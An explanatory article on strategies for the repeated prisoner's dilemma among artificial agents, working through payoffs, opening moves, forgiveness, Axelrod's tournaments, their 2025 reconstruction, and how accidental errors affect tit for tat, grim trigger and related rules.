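# Starting with cooperation or with retaliation in repeated games between artificial agents

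## Opening moves and responses in a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Cooperating helps the other player at a cost to oneself, while defecting takes the selfish gain. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In early 1950, Flood and Dresher got two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

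In a repeated game, unlike a single-round one, a player can reward or punish what its partner did in the previous round, so each player needs an opening move and a rule for responding. One approach is to cooperate first and then respond to what the partner does. A harsher approach is to punish every defection without forgiving, or to defect from the start. Researchers have tested these approaches on hand-written programs, learning algorithms and, more recently, language models.

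### One round and many

Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting against a defector. Defection is better in both cases, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing just their own choice.

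The usual letters for the four payoffs are T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated versions normally also require R to exceed the average of T and S. Here 3 exceeds 2.5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average half a point less per round than two who cooperate.

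It also matters whether the players know when the game will end. If both know there will be exactly ten rounds, there is an argument for defecting in all of them. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect there. Nothing done in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. People seldom play that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in long games of fixed length, people behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The argument also requires a great deal of certainty. If a player believes the partner might simply return cooperation for cooperation, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until near the end.

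Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that after every round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability δ. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ = 0.9. Because the players never know that a round is the last, they have no final round from which to begin backward induction.

### Two choices inside every strategy

A strategy for the repeated game is a complete plan of play, which for an artificial agent is a program or a trained network. It consists of an opening move, which the agent makes in round one before it has seen anything of its partner, and a response rule, which sets how later moves depend on what has happened so far. Six strategies recur in the literature.

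| Strategy | Round one | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | Copy the partner's last move |
| Suspicious tit for tat | Defect | Copy the partner's last move |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Generous tit for tat | Cooperate | Copy the partner's last move, but overlook a defection with some fixed probability |
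| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | Cooperate | Repeat one's own last move after earning 5 or 3, change it after 1 or 0 |

Tit for tat and grim trigger both open with cooperation and both retaliate, meaning that they defect in response to a defection, so "cooperation or retaliation" is a poor name for the choice among these strategies. The two differ in forgiveness, the return to cooperation after a partner has defected. Tit for tat returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does, while grim trigger never does. Suspicious tit for tat uses the same response rule as tit for tat and differs only in the first round, when it defects. An experiment that compares tit for tat with always defect therefore changes both the opening and the response, and its result cannot show which of them caused a difference in outcomes.

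Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose tournaments made tit for tat famous, called a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect. This is stricter than requiring cooperation in round one, since a program that cooperates once and then defects before its partner does is not nice. Grim trigger is nice because it never defects first, even though it responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

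*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) represents a strategy that looks back one round as a list of five numbers, which keeps the opening move separate from the responses. The first number is the probability of cooperating in round one. The other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round: both players cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player itself defected, or both defected. Tit for tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), and suspicious tit for tat, which opens with defection, is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1).

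Many models leave out the first number, which sets the opening move. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) uses only the four response numbers, in an infinitely repeated game where later rounds count as much as early ones. Leaving out the opening doesn't affect the long-run result if the response rules are random enough that the opening eventually stops influencing play. For example, when generous tit for tat plays suspicious tit for tat, the generous player eventually cooperates after a defection, and both cooperate from then on. The earlier defections then have no effect on the average payoff over infinitely many rounds. They would affect the average in a ten-round game, and without the generosity, the opening would affect it even in an infinite game. Findings from such models therefore apply to the response rule but not to the opening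 move.

### Ten rounds by hand

Short matches between the simplest strategies show how much the opening move and the responses are each worth. The players are fixed programs that ignore which round is last.

Two tit for tat players cooperate in round one, copy each other's cooperation and earn 3 points a round, or 30 each over ten rounds. If one of them is suspicious and defects first, it gets 5 points in round one and the other gets 0. Each then copies the other's last move, so the roles swap every round. Each player earns 5 points in five rounds and 0 in the other five, for a total of 25. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this pattern deadlock, in which two programs that could cooperate trade defections because each answers a defection with another.

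Two suspicious players do far worse. Both defect in round one, then keep copying each other's defection, and finish with 10 apiece. Their response rule isn't hostile, since either would have cooperated in round two if the other had cooperated in round one.

Grim trigger's match against suspicious tit for tat begins as tit for tat's did, with only the suspicious player defecting in round one and only grim trigger defecting in round two. In round three the suspicious player copies that defection while grim trigger keeps defecting, so each player earns 1 point in each of the last eight rounds and finishes with 13. Against always defect, tit for tat loses the first round 0 to 5 and then defects in every later round, for a final score of 9 to 14.

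| Match over ten rounds | Course of play | First player | Second player | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat v. tit for tat | Cooperation throughout | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Tit for tat v. suspicious tit for tat | Alternating defections | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Suspicious v. suspicious tit for tat | Mutual defection throughout | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Grim trigger v. suspicious tit for tat | One sole defection each, then mutual defection | 13 | 13 | 26 |
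| Tit for tat v. always defect | One sole defection, then mutual defection | 9 | 14 | 23 |

Only the opening moves differ across the first three rows. The pair's total falls by 10 points when one player opens with defection and by 40 when both do. The second and fourth rows differ only in one player's response rule, and replacing tit for tat with grim trigger lowers the total by 24. The same replacement makes no difference against tit for tat, where both rules score 30, or against always defect, where both lose 9 to 14. Grim trigger's refusal to forgive matters only against a partner that defects and would later have returned to cooperation.

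A partner more forgiving than tit for tat would score higher against the suspicious player. If it ignored the first defection and kept cooperating, it would earn nothing in round one and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 27, compared with tit for tat's 25. The suspicious player would earn 32. According to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the reason for programming suspicion is that a player that opens with defection gains from partners that do not retaliate at once. Tit for two tats is such a partner, because it retaliates only after two defections in a row.

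### The price of a cooperative opening

Suppose an agent chooses its first move and then copies its partner's previous move in every later round. It expects to play ten rounds against a partner that plays either tit for tat or always defect. Against always defect, opening with cooperation earns 9 points, 1 fewer than opening with defection. Against tit for tat, it earns 30 points, 5 more than opening with defection.

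If a share q of possible partners play tit for tat, cooperating first is better when 5q > 1 − q, that is, when q > 1/6. This threshold is low because the loss happens only once, but the gain builds up over the rounds in which one player would otherwise have defected while the other cooperated.

The required share of reciprocating partners depends on the length of the match. Over any even number of rounds n, the gain against tit for tat is n/2, so more than half the partners must reciprocate in a two-round match, but only one in 51 in a hundred-round match. The share also depends on the match stopping at an even round, after the victim of the first defection has had its turn to retaliate. If the game has a continuation probability of 0.9, and so lasts ten rounds on average, the required share rises from 0.17 to about 0.21, because some matches end before the victim can retaliate for the last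 defection.

The threshold also depends on which strategy tit for tat is compared with. Against a reciprocator, tit for tat earns 30 − 14 = 16 more than always defect, so with the same partners the threshold drops to one partner in 17. This does not make the case for opening cooperatively much stronger, because most of the extra gain comes from the response rule. Always defect gives up every later chance to cooperate. Economists who study repeated games with human subjects use a similar figure, the "basin of attraction" of always defect, which is the lowest probability a player must assign to having a cooperative partner for cooperating to be worthwhile.

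With other partners, the cooperative opening gains 15 points against suspicious tit for tat (25 instead of 10) and 17 against grim trigger (30 instead of 13). It loses 2 points against an unconditional cooperator, which would not have punished a single defection. Opening with defection therefore does better by one point against hostile partners and by two against very forgiving ones, but it does worse, by a larger margin, against all partners that reciprocate promptly.

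### How likely the next round must be

When the game continues after each round with probability δ instead of having a fixed length, cooperation can be the better choice if δ is high enough. Against a partner playing grim trigger, cooperating throughout earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 5 and then at best 1 in every later round, for an expected total of at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 3 for cooperation and 5 − 4δ for defection. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when δ is at least 1/2, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. For general payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

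Tit for tat punishes defection less severely, so the game must be expected to last longer for cooperation to pay off. An agent that opens with defection and then copies its partner's previous move earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperation still earns 3/(1 − δ). Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), cooperation earns more when 3(1 + δ) > 5, which means δ is above 2/3 and the game lasts more than three rounds on average. In general, δ must be above (T − R)/(R − S).

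Between the two thresholds, a player facing tit for tat does worse by always defecting than by cooperating, but can still gain by defecting first and accepting the punishment. At δ = 0.6, the player expects 7.5 points from steady cooperation, 6.5 from always defecting and about 7.8 from suspicious tit for tat. The early defection is profitable because tit for tat cooperates again once the offender does. Grim trigger never does, so its threat can keep a partner cooperating in a shorter game. Its severity is a disadvantage when somebody defects anyway, as in the match that ended 13 to 13.

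### Why theory does not settle the opening

Both thresholds assume a partner who is already willing to cooperate. Against a partner that always defects, the length of the game doesn't matter, because each cooperative move earns 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change what the partner does later. Two players who always defect are therefore in equilibrium at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, even though a long future can also make cooperation an equilibrium.

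Two suspicious players, by contrast, defect throughout a ten-round match but are not in equilibrium. If one of them opened with cooperation and kept the same response rule, it would earn 25 instead of 10. Both situations produce ten rounds of mutual defection, so an observer would need to know the response rules to see that a single cooperative move could break the pattern in one of them.

According to the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists long before anyone published it, almost any average payoff can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future. The moves of the game must be able to produce that payoff, and each player must get more than it could secure alone (here, 1 point a round). The proof relies on a threat. For example, the players might settle on cooperating in odd rounds and defecting in even ones, for an average of 2 points, with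 each defecting forever if the other departs from the pattern. If they care enough about future rounds, neither will depart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, as a result, there is an equilibrium for every frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always.

Stricter definitions of equilibrium do not single out the cooperative opening either. Subgame perfection, for example, requires that the players' plans remain best replies after any history of play, including histories that those plans would never produce. Tit for tat generally fails this test. If one of two tit for tat players defected once, the other would do better to forgive than to copy, by the same arithmetic that gave 27 against 25. This flaw matters in practice when players can make the wrong move by accident. Grim trigger passes the test when δ is at least 1/2, provided that a defection by either player sets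 off the permanent punishment, so this refinement favours the less forgiving rule.

Human players do not always converge on cooperation, even with experience. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007) had people play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas. As players gained experience, cooperation declined where it could not be an equilibrium, but it did not always grow where it could. The published version of the article quotes a complaint by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, two leading theorists of repeated games, that "the theory does not make sharp predictions." Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), pooled data from many such experiments and found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium. The thresholds are therefore useful for identifying where cooperation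 might appear, but they are a weak guide to whether it will.

No strategy is best against all partners. Always defecting is the best reply to partners that ignore past moves, but if all the partners play grim trigger and the game is long, even unconditional cooperation beats any strategy that defects early.

### Three measures of success

Tit for tat scored 9 against always defect's 14, and whether it did badly depends on the measure. One measure is the joint payoff, the sum of both players' scores, which was 23 out of a possible 60. Another is a player's average score across all its partners. A third is whether the player scored more than its partner in a given match.

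Tit for tat fails by that last measure. As *Tit for Tattling* (2022) points out, it never beats another strategy head to head, because it always cooperates at least as many times as its partner does. But *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) proves that, in a certain class of games, no opponent can get further ahead of a tit for tat player than the largest payoff difference in a single round, however long the match. Games in this class have an exact potential, a single function that tracks what any player gains by switching moves. The prisoner's dilemma above has one, since switching to defection gains either player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The largest payoff difference in one round is 5, which is also the gap between 14 and 9, and the gap would still be 5 after a thousand rounds against always defect.

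Ranking players by average score can reverse their ranking by head-to-head results. Suppose two tit for tat players and two permanent defectors each play one ten-round match against every other player. Each tit for tat player scores 30 against the other and 9 against each defector, for a total of 48. Each defector scores 14 against each tit for tat player and 10 against the other defector, for a total of 38. The defectors finish last even though they lose no matches. Similarly, tit for tat had the highest average score in Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent it played.

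Models of selection dynamics, in which strategies that score well become more common, also depend on average payoffs. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, an individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model, and the more the role model's payoff exceeds its own, the more likely it is to copy the role model's strategy. In the group of four, such imitation would tend to spread tit for tat. But in a group of one tit for tat player and three defectors, the tit for tat player totals 27 and each defector totals 34. The tit for tat player still opens with cooperation and still retaliates, but none of its opponents cooperate.

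## Axelrod's computer tournaments and their 2025 reconstruction

Around 1980, Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma played one another. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the first as a primer on playing the game well. Axelrod recruited its entrants mainly from experts in game theory. Tit for tat won both tournaments, and its wins remain the best-known evidence for opening with cooperation and then reciprocating. The published scores also allow comparisons that can't be made from the rankings, including one between tit for tat and grim trigger.

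### The first tournament

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. Axelrod added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Every program played a 200-round match against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get more stable scores. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two players who always cooperated earned 600 points each per match, and two who always defected earned 200 each. The program with the highest average score over its 15 matches won.

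Axelrod (1984) reports in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that the eight nice entries took the top eight places. Their averages ran from 472 to 504, while the best of the other entries averaged 401. For this comparison, Axelrod also counted programs as nice if they first defected in the last couple of rounds. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the shortest entry and had the highest average, 504. Nice programs scored about 600 points with each other, and there were enough of them that these matches raised their averages well above the rest.

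That gap between nice and other entries does not measure the value of a cooperative opening. An entry called Joss opened with cooperation and played tit for tat, except that it defected one time in ten after its partner had cooperated. In the match against tit for tat that Axelrod printed, both programs cooperated until Joss defected in round six, and they then took turns defecting. Another unprovoked defection in round 25 started a second series of alternating defections, and from then on both defected in every round. Joss won that match 241 to 236, but it averaged 304 over the whole tournament and finished twelfth. Since it retaliated just as tit for tat did, its occasional unprovoked defections account for the 200 points between their averages.

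Better evidence on the opening comes from a program called Downing. It estimated how often its partner cooperated after Downing's own cooperation and after its own defection, then chose the moves with the best expected long-run payoff. At the start it had no data and set both probabilities at one half. Defection is the best response to a partner that cooperates equally often either way, so Downing defected in the first two rounds. Many programs retaliated, and it finished tenth with 391 points. Axelrod later calculated that Downing would have averaged 542 points and won easily if its initial estimates had treated partners as responsive. Only the estimates it used before it had evidence about its partner would have changed, so most of the 150-point difference came from its opening moves. However, this evidence comes from one program in one tournament, where most partners reciprocated.

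### Grim trigger among the nice entries

Grim trigger competed under the name Friedman. Axelrod's book describes it as the lowest-scoring of the nice entries, but in the full score matrix, which Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, it ranks seventh of the eight nice entries, a point or two ahead of one called Davis.

Friedman and tit for tat differed only in forgiveness. Each earned a total of 4,790 points against the eight nice programs, including a copy of itself, so the difference in their overall scores came entirely from the other seven matches.

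| Partner | Tit for tat's score | Friedman's score |
|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp | 597 | 307 |
| Downing | 597 | 207 |
| Feld | 280 | 235 |
| Joss | 225 | 213 |
| Tullock | 279 | 263 |
| Unnamed entry | 359 | 489 |
| Random | 441 | 598 |

Because it retaliated permanently, Friedman scored 680 fewer points than tit for tat against Graaskamp and Downing, two programs that defected but then settled into almost unbroken cooperation with tit for tat. It scored 287 more than tit for tat against Random and the unnamed entry, which both kept cooperating some of the time after Friedman had stopped. Over 15 matches, forgiving earned tit for tat an average of 31 more points a match than Friedman.

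When both players' scores are added together, tit for tat had the highest average payoff of any entry, at 1,011 points a match out of a possible 1,200. Friedman's matches averaged 889, the lowest among the nice programs.

Most of this comes from two partners, and one attempt to repeat the tournament produced a different ranking. The original code has not survived, so Un peu de math's *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on a mathematics and programming blog, used versions that programmers had rewritten from Axelrod's descriptions. Over 500 repetitions, an entry called Grofman came first, grim trigger sixth and tit for tat eighth, with similar scores. The same eight nice programs again took the top eight places. The published descriptions are imprecise in places, including the description of Graaskamp, one of the two partners that most affected grim trigger's score.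 The advantage of niceness therefore looks secure among these programs, but the advantage of tit for tat over grim trigger depends on details that nobody can now check.

### The second tournament

Axelrod sent the results of the first tournament and his analysis to everyone who entered the second. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) stresses that entrants could design their programs with those results in mind. The tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, largely through announcements in magazines for owners of small computers. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors in eight fields. The program Random brought the field to 63. The payoffs stayed the same, but the players no longer knew how long a match would last. Under the rules, each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gave a median match length of 200 rounds. In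 practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair.

Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, nobody else did, and it won again. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including all of the top fifteen except Paul Harrington's program, which came eighth. Only one of the bottom fifteen was nice. The correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58 across all entries.

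Many entrants in the second tournament had concluded from the first that it helps to forgive. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. The field now included programs that exploited slow retaliation. One of them, Tester, defected in the first round. If its partner retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played tit for tat for the rest of the game. If not, it cooperated for two rounds and then defected every other round. Tester never defected twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliated. Once Tester began defecting every other round, it averaged 4 points a round and tit for two tats averaged 1.5. Against tit for tat, Tester returned to cooperation after each had defected once.

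The optimistic version of Downing, which would have won the first tournament, also did badly against Tester and finished in the bottom half. Evidently, a program that opened by cooperating also had to respond promptly to defection to do well. But the exploiters gained little. Tester came 46th, and Tranquilizer, which cooperated for a dozen rounds or more before defecting occasionally, came 27th. Each earned a higher score than tit for tat did when playing fewer than a third of the programs in the field.

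Axelrod then simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. Each generation, a program's share of the population grew in proportion to its score, and no new strategies could enter. Tit for tat led throughout. Harrington's program prospered for about 200 generations, but its score fell as the weaker programs it exploited died out, and it was extinct by generation 1,000.

### Winning without outscoring anyone

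Tit for tat won these contests although it can never outscore its partner in a match. In the first tournament it tied eight matches, including the one against its copy, and lost the other seven by five points or fewer. Its score was therefore always about half of the joint payoff, averaging 504.5 points out of 1,011, and it could reach a high average only through matches that went well for both players. The runner-up, by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, took a larger share of the joint payoff, averaging 500 points to its partners' 454, but the smaller total left it just behind tit for tat. Joss outscored at least ten of its fourteen partners but came twelfth, because most of those wins came in matches where both sides did badly.

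### How reciprocators enter a population of defectors

Reciprocators were common in both tournaments, but a single tit for tat player in a population of permanent defectors does worse than everyone around it. In 1981 Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton argued in the journal *Science* that reciprocators can still establish themselves if they arrive in a cluster and so meet one another more often than they would by chance.

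Axelrod's book works through the numbers for a continuation probability of 0.9. Two permanent defectors expect 10 points each from a match. A tit for tat player expects 9 from a defector and 30 from another tit for tat player. If a share p of its matches are with its own kind, it averages 30p + 9(1 − p). The defectors are so numerous that they meet almost nobody else, and they average 10. The newcomers do better when

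30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

At δ = 0.9, the newcomers can outscore the defectors if about one in 21 of their meetings is with each other. With these payoffs, the threshold for any continuation probability δ is (1 − δ)/(3 − δ), which gives one in five at δ = 0.5 and about one in 580 at the value Axelrod announced for his second tournament. Clustering matters less once there are enough newcomers for defectors to meet them too. If meetings are completely random, the threshold is one partner in 17, as in the previous section.

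By the same arithmetic, suspicious tit for tat players would earn 10 points from each other and 10 from the defectors, so they would gain nothing however often they met. Grim trigger players would earn 30 from each other and 9 from the defectors, as tit for tat players do, so they would also need one meeting in 21 to be with each other. To get cooperation started, players must therefore cooperate unprovoked, but they need not forgive. They also need not cooperate in round one. Axelrod shows that a later first attempt leaves the threshold unchanged, because delay shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion.

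He also proves that a nice strategy that can resist a lone newcomer can resist a cluster, a protection that permanent defectors lack. Resistance here means only that no newcomer earns more than the residents. Unconditional cooperators in a tit for tat population earn the same as the residents, so this condition doesn't prevent them from becoming common by chance, and a later defector could then easily exploit them.

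### Rerunning the second tournament

Axelrod ran his second tournament once, with five matches per pair, and some of the programs made random choices. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, measured how much chance affected the result. The entries survive as Fortran code in a file at the University of Michigan. The researchers changed the code only where modern compilers required it and ran the original functions inside Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies. Axelrod's account gives four of the five match lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), and they inferred the fifth, 156, from the average.

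In 25,000 reruns, tit for tat won about 63% of the time, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, won about 31%. Their average scores were 2.878 and 2.861 points a round. Tit for tat was the most likely winner in 1980, but with different random numbers another program would have won more than a third of the time. Borufsen's program closely resembled tit for tat but had extra rules for escaping from mutual and alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it also checked whether its partner seemed random or very uncooperative, and if so, it switched to defecting.

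Most other programs stayed within three places of their original rank. Among the leaders, Danny Champion's entry fell the furthest, from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code that could carry a count over from one match to the next, and they used a corrected version. Nobody knows whether the bug affected Axelrod's own run.

Programs in the reruns cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues say this is because the entrants had read that tit for tat won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Axelrod himself wrote that part of tit for tat's success might be that other programs anticipated its presence. Most entrants in the first tournament also knew that tit for tat had done well in a preliminary contest. Its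 two victories are therefore weaker evidence than wins in two independent trials would be.

To test how much the result depended on which strategies entered, Knight and colleagues added one to four strategies from a pool of 209 that had not taken part. They recorded matches between all 272 strategies, with 250 repetitions of each match length, and combined the results into every possible enlarged tournament.

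| Strategies added | Possible tournaments | Won by tit for tat | Won by Borufsen's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

The 85% does not show that an extra entrant helped tit for tat improve on its 63%, because the reruns were single tournaments, each affected by chance, whereas these scores are averages over many repetitions. Knight and colleagues do not explain the dip at three. Newcomers won fewer than 2% of the tournaments even when there were four of them.

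With four additions, the original programs still make up 94% of the field, so this tests small changes. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight takes the result as a sign of how well the field suited tit for tat and concludes that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake." Tit for tat lost first place when the researchers added 1% noise, and also when they entered all 209 other strategies at once.

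### Format, criterion and payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues had raised a different doubt ten years earlier. They argued that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's format, how Axelrod measured success and the payoffs he chose. The reconstruction kept all three, so its reruns cannot directly test their argument.

To test the effect of the format, they used the scores from the first tournament but divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won in only 11% of the 756,756 possible divisions, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and nearly 25% for one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but usually lost there.

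The scores suggest this happened only because both programs defected in the last two rounds, when tit for tat had time for only one reply. Each beat tit for tat by 600 points to 595, which is the result of 198 rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one sole defection and one mutual defection. The eight nice programs' total scores over eight matches range only from 4,789 to 4,794, so these last two rounds decide a final between them. The second tournament removed that advantage by hiding the match lengths, and tit for tat won it. The objection about format also doesn't weaken the case for niceness, since the eight nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments.

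Changing the criterion for winning has a larger effect. If the winner is the program that outscores the most partners, tit for tat comes last, with no wins. Rapoport and colleagues found no significant correlation between the ranking by wins and the ranking by points in the first tournament. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45. Wins are a poor guide to joint payoff, on which tit for tat came first.

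The objection about payoffs is the hardest to dismiss. Rapoport and colleagues propose a prisoner's dilemma in which sole defection earns 200 points, mutual cooperation 1, mutual defection −1 and sole cooperation −200. One unanswered defection would wipe out a player's earnings from 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. They conjecture that tit for tat might not win such a tournament, but they did not run it. Axelrod's own cluster calculation, applied to these payoffs, shows how much they can matter. At a continuation probability of 0.9, two tit for tat players would expect 10 points each, two permanent defectors −10 each, and a tit for tat player facing a defector −209. To outscore the defectors, tit for tat players would need about ten in eleven of their meetings to be with each other, compared with one in 21 under Axelrod's payoffs.

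## Retaliation when moves can go wrong by accident

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the moves they chose. An agent with faulty code or an unreliable connection may make a move it didn't choose, and its partner can't see whether the move was intended. Researchers model such accidents as noise, a small chance that an intended move is replaced by its opposite. Suppose that chance is 1% for every move, and the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0.

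### One accident between two tit for tat players

Two tit for tat players, A and B, have cooperated for three rounds. In round four, A means to cooperate but defects.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 4 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 7 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
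| 8 | Defects | Defects by accident | 1, 1 |
| 9 onwards | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |

From round four each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Suspicious tit for tat produces the same pattern by defecting first. The alternation continues until another error. In round eight, B accidentally defects when it was due to cooperate, and the pair falls into mutual defection. If A had instead made the equally likely error of cooperating in that round, both would have gone back to steady cooperation.

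Over a long match the average falls to 2.25 points a round, however rare errors are. Each player copies the other's last move, so A's move in round one determines B's move in round two, which determines A's move in round three, and so on. B's move in round one starts a second chain. The chains never affect each other, and each error switches one of them from cooperation to defection or back. Because switches in both directions are equally likely, each chain eventually has an even chance of being on cooperation. The four possible results of a round are then equally common, and the average is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

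The error rate determines only how quickly this happens. If ε is the chance of an error, the move in each chain is cooperation in round *t* with probability (1 + x)/2, where x = (1 − 2ε)ᵗ, and each player's expected payoff in that round is (9 + 4x − x²)/4. With a 1% error rate, the expected payoff is 2.90 points in round 10, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. Over 200 rounds, the length of a match in Axelrod's first tournament, each player would expect about 492 points, compared with 600 without errors.

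Two grim trigger players do much worse. If A defects by accident in round four, B starts punishing it permanently in round five. A has not yet seen B defect, so it still cooperates in round five, and both defect from round six on. Later errors can't restore cooperation, because neither player will choose to cooperate again. In the long run they average 1.03 points a round, with the 0.03 coming from occasional accidental cooperation. Each would expect about 300 points over 200 rounds.

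In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) writes that grim trigger "seems like a good idea, but isn't." Its threat gives a partner the strongest possible reason never to defect, but only if the partner knows about it, and the programs in his tournaments had no way to announce a threat. Even a partner that knew about the threat could still defect by accident.

### Ways to end the retaliation

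Generous tit for tat overlooks a defection with some probability q. More generosity ends a feud sooner, but too much gives the partner a reason to defect deliberately. In a long match, a defection gains the partner at most 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3). The generous player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q, and retaliation lowers the partner's score by at least 3 points (0 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates in that round, 1 instead of 5 if it defects). The partner can benefit from defecting only if 2 > 3(1 − q), so the generous player can safely overlook up to a third of defections. In a game with continuation probability δ, the match may end before the generous player can retaliate, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ). This limit is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and reaches zero at δ = 2/3, below which even tit for tat cannot deter an early defection.

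When q is 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of the agents overlooks a defection. A round with one defector yields 5 points in total instead of 6, so the pair loses one point for the accident and one for each retaliation, or about 3 points in all.

Permanent defectors exploit this generosity. Against generous tit for tat, always defect earns 5 points in a third of the rounds and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.33, while the generous player averages 0.67. If the generous player used tit for tat instead, both would average about 1. The defector would still have done better by cooperating and earning 3 per round, so generosity does not make defection the better choice, but a generous player who meets many defectors loses a lot of points.

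Contrite tit for tat avoids that loss by keeping track of who was at fault. Both players begin in good standing. A player loses good standing if it defects when the rule requires it to cooperate, and regains it by cooperating once. Under the rule, a player defects only if its own standing is good and its partner's is not. When A defects by accident, it loses its standing. In the next round B defects and A cooperates, and after that both cooperate. The accident leaves each player one point worse off. A permanent defector gains no more from a contrite player than it does from tit for tat.

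Axelrod discusses a rule called Moderate Envy that works much the same way and needs only a count of each player's defections. It defects whenever the partner has defected more often than the player itself. Without noise, it plays exactly like tit for tat. After an accident, the victim retaliates once, which evens the count and ends the feud.

Contrition works only if the player at fault knows it is at fault. Suppose A cooperates but B mistakenly sees a defection. B punishes A, A regards the punishment as unprovoked and punishes B, and the two keep taking turns punishing each other, as tit for tat players do. A contrite player also can't end a feud that an ordinary tit for tat partner started by mistake, because its justified retaliation provokes the partner to retaliate in turn.

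An agent playing win-stay, lose-shift responds only to its own last payoff and does not track who was at fault. Suppose A and B both use this strategy and A defects by accident. A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes just two rounds after the accident. The accident and the round of mutual defection leave the pair with 5 points less than if both had kept cooperating.

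This rule does badly against always defect because it cooperates every other round, averaging half a point per round while the defector averages 3. Tit for tat would cooperate only in the first round.

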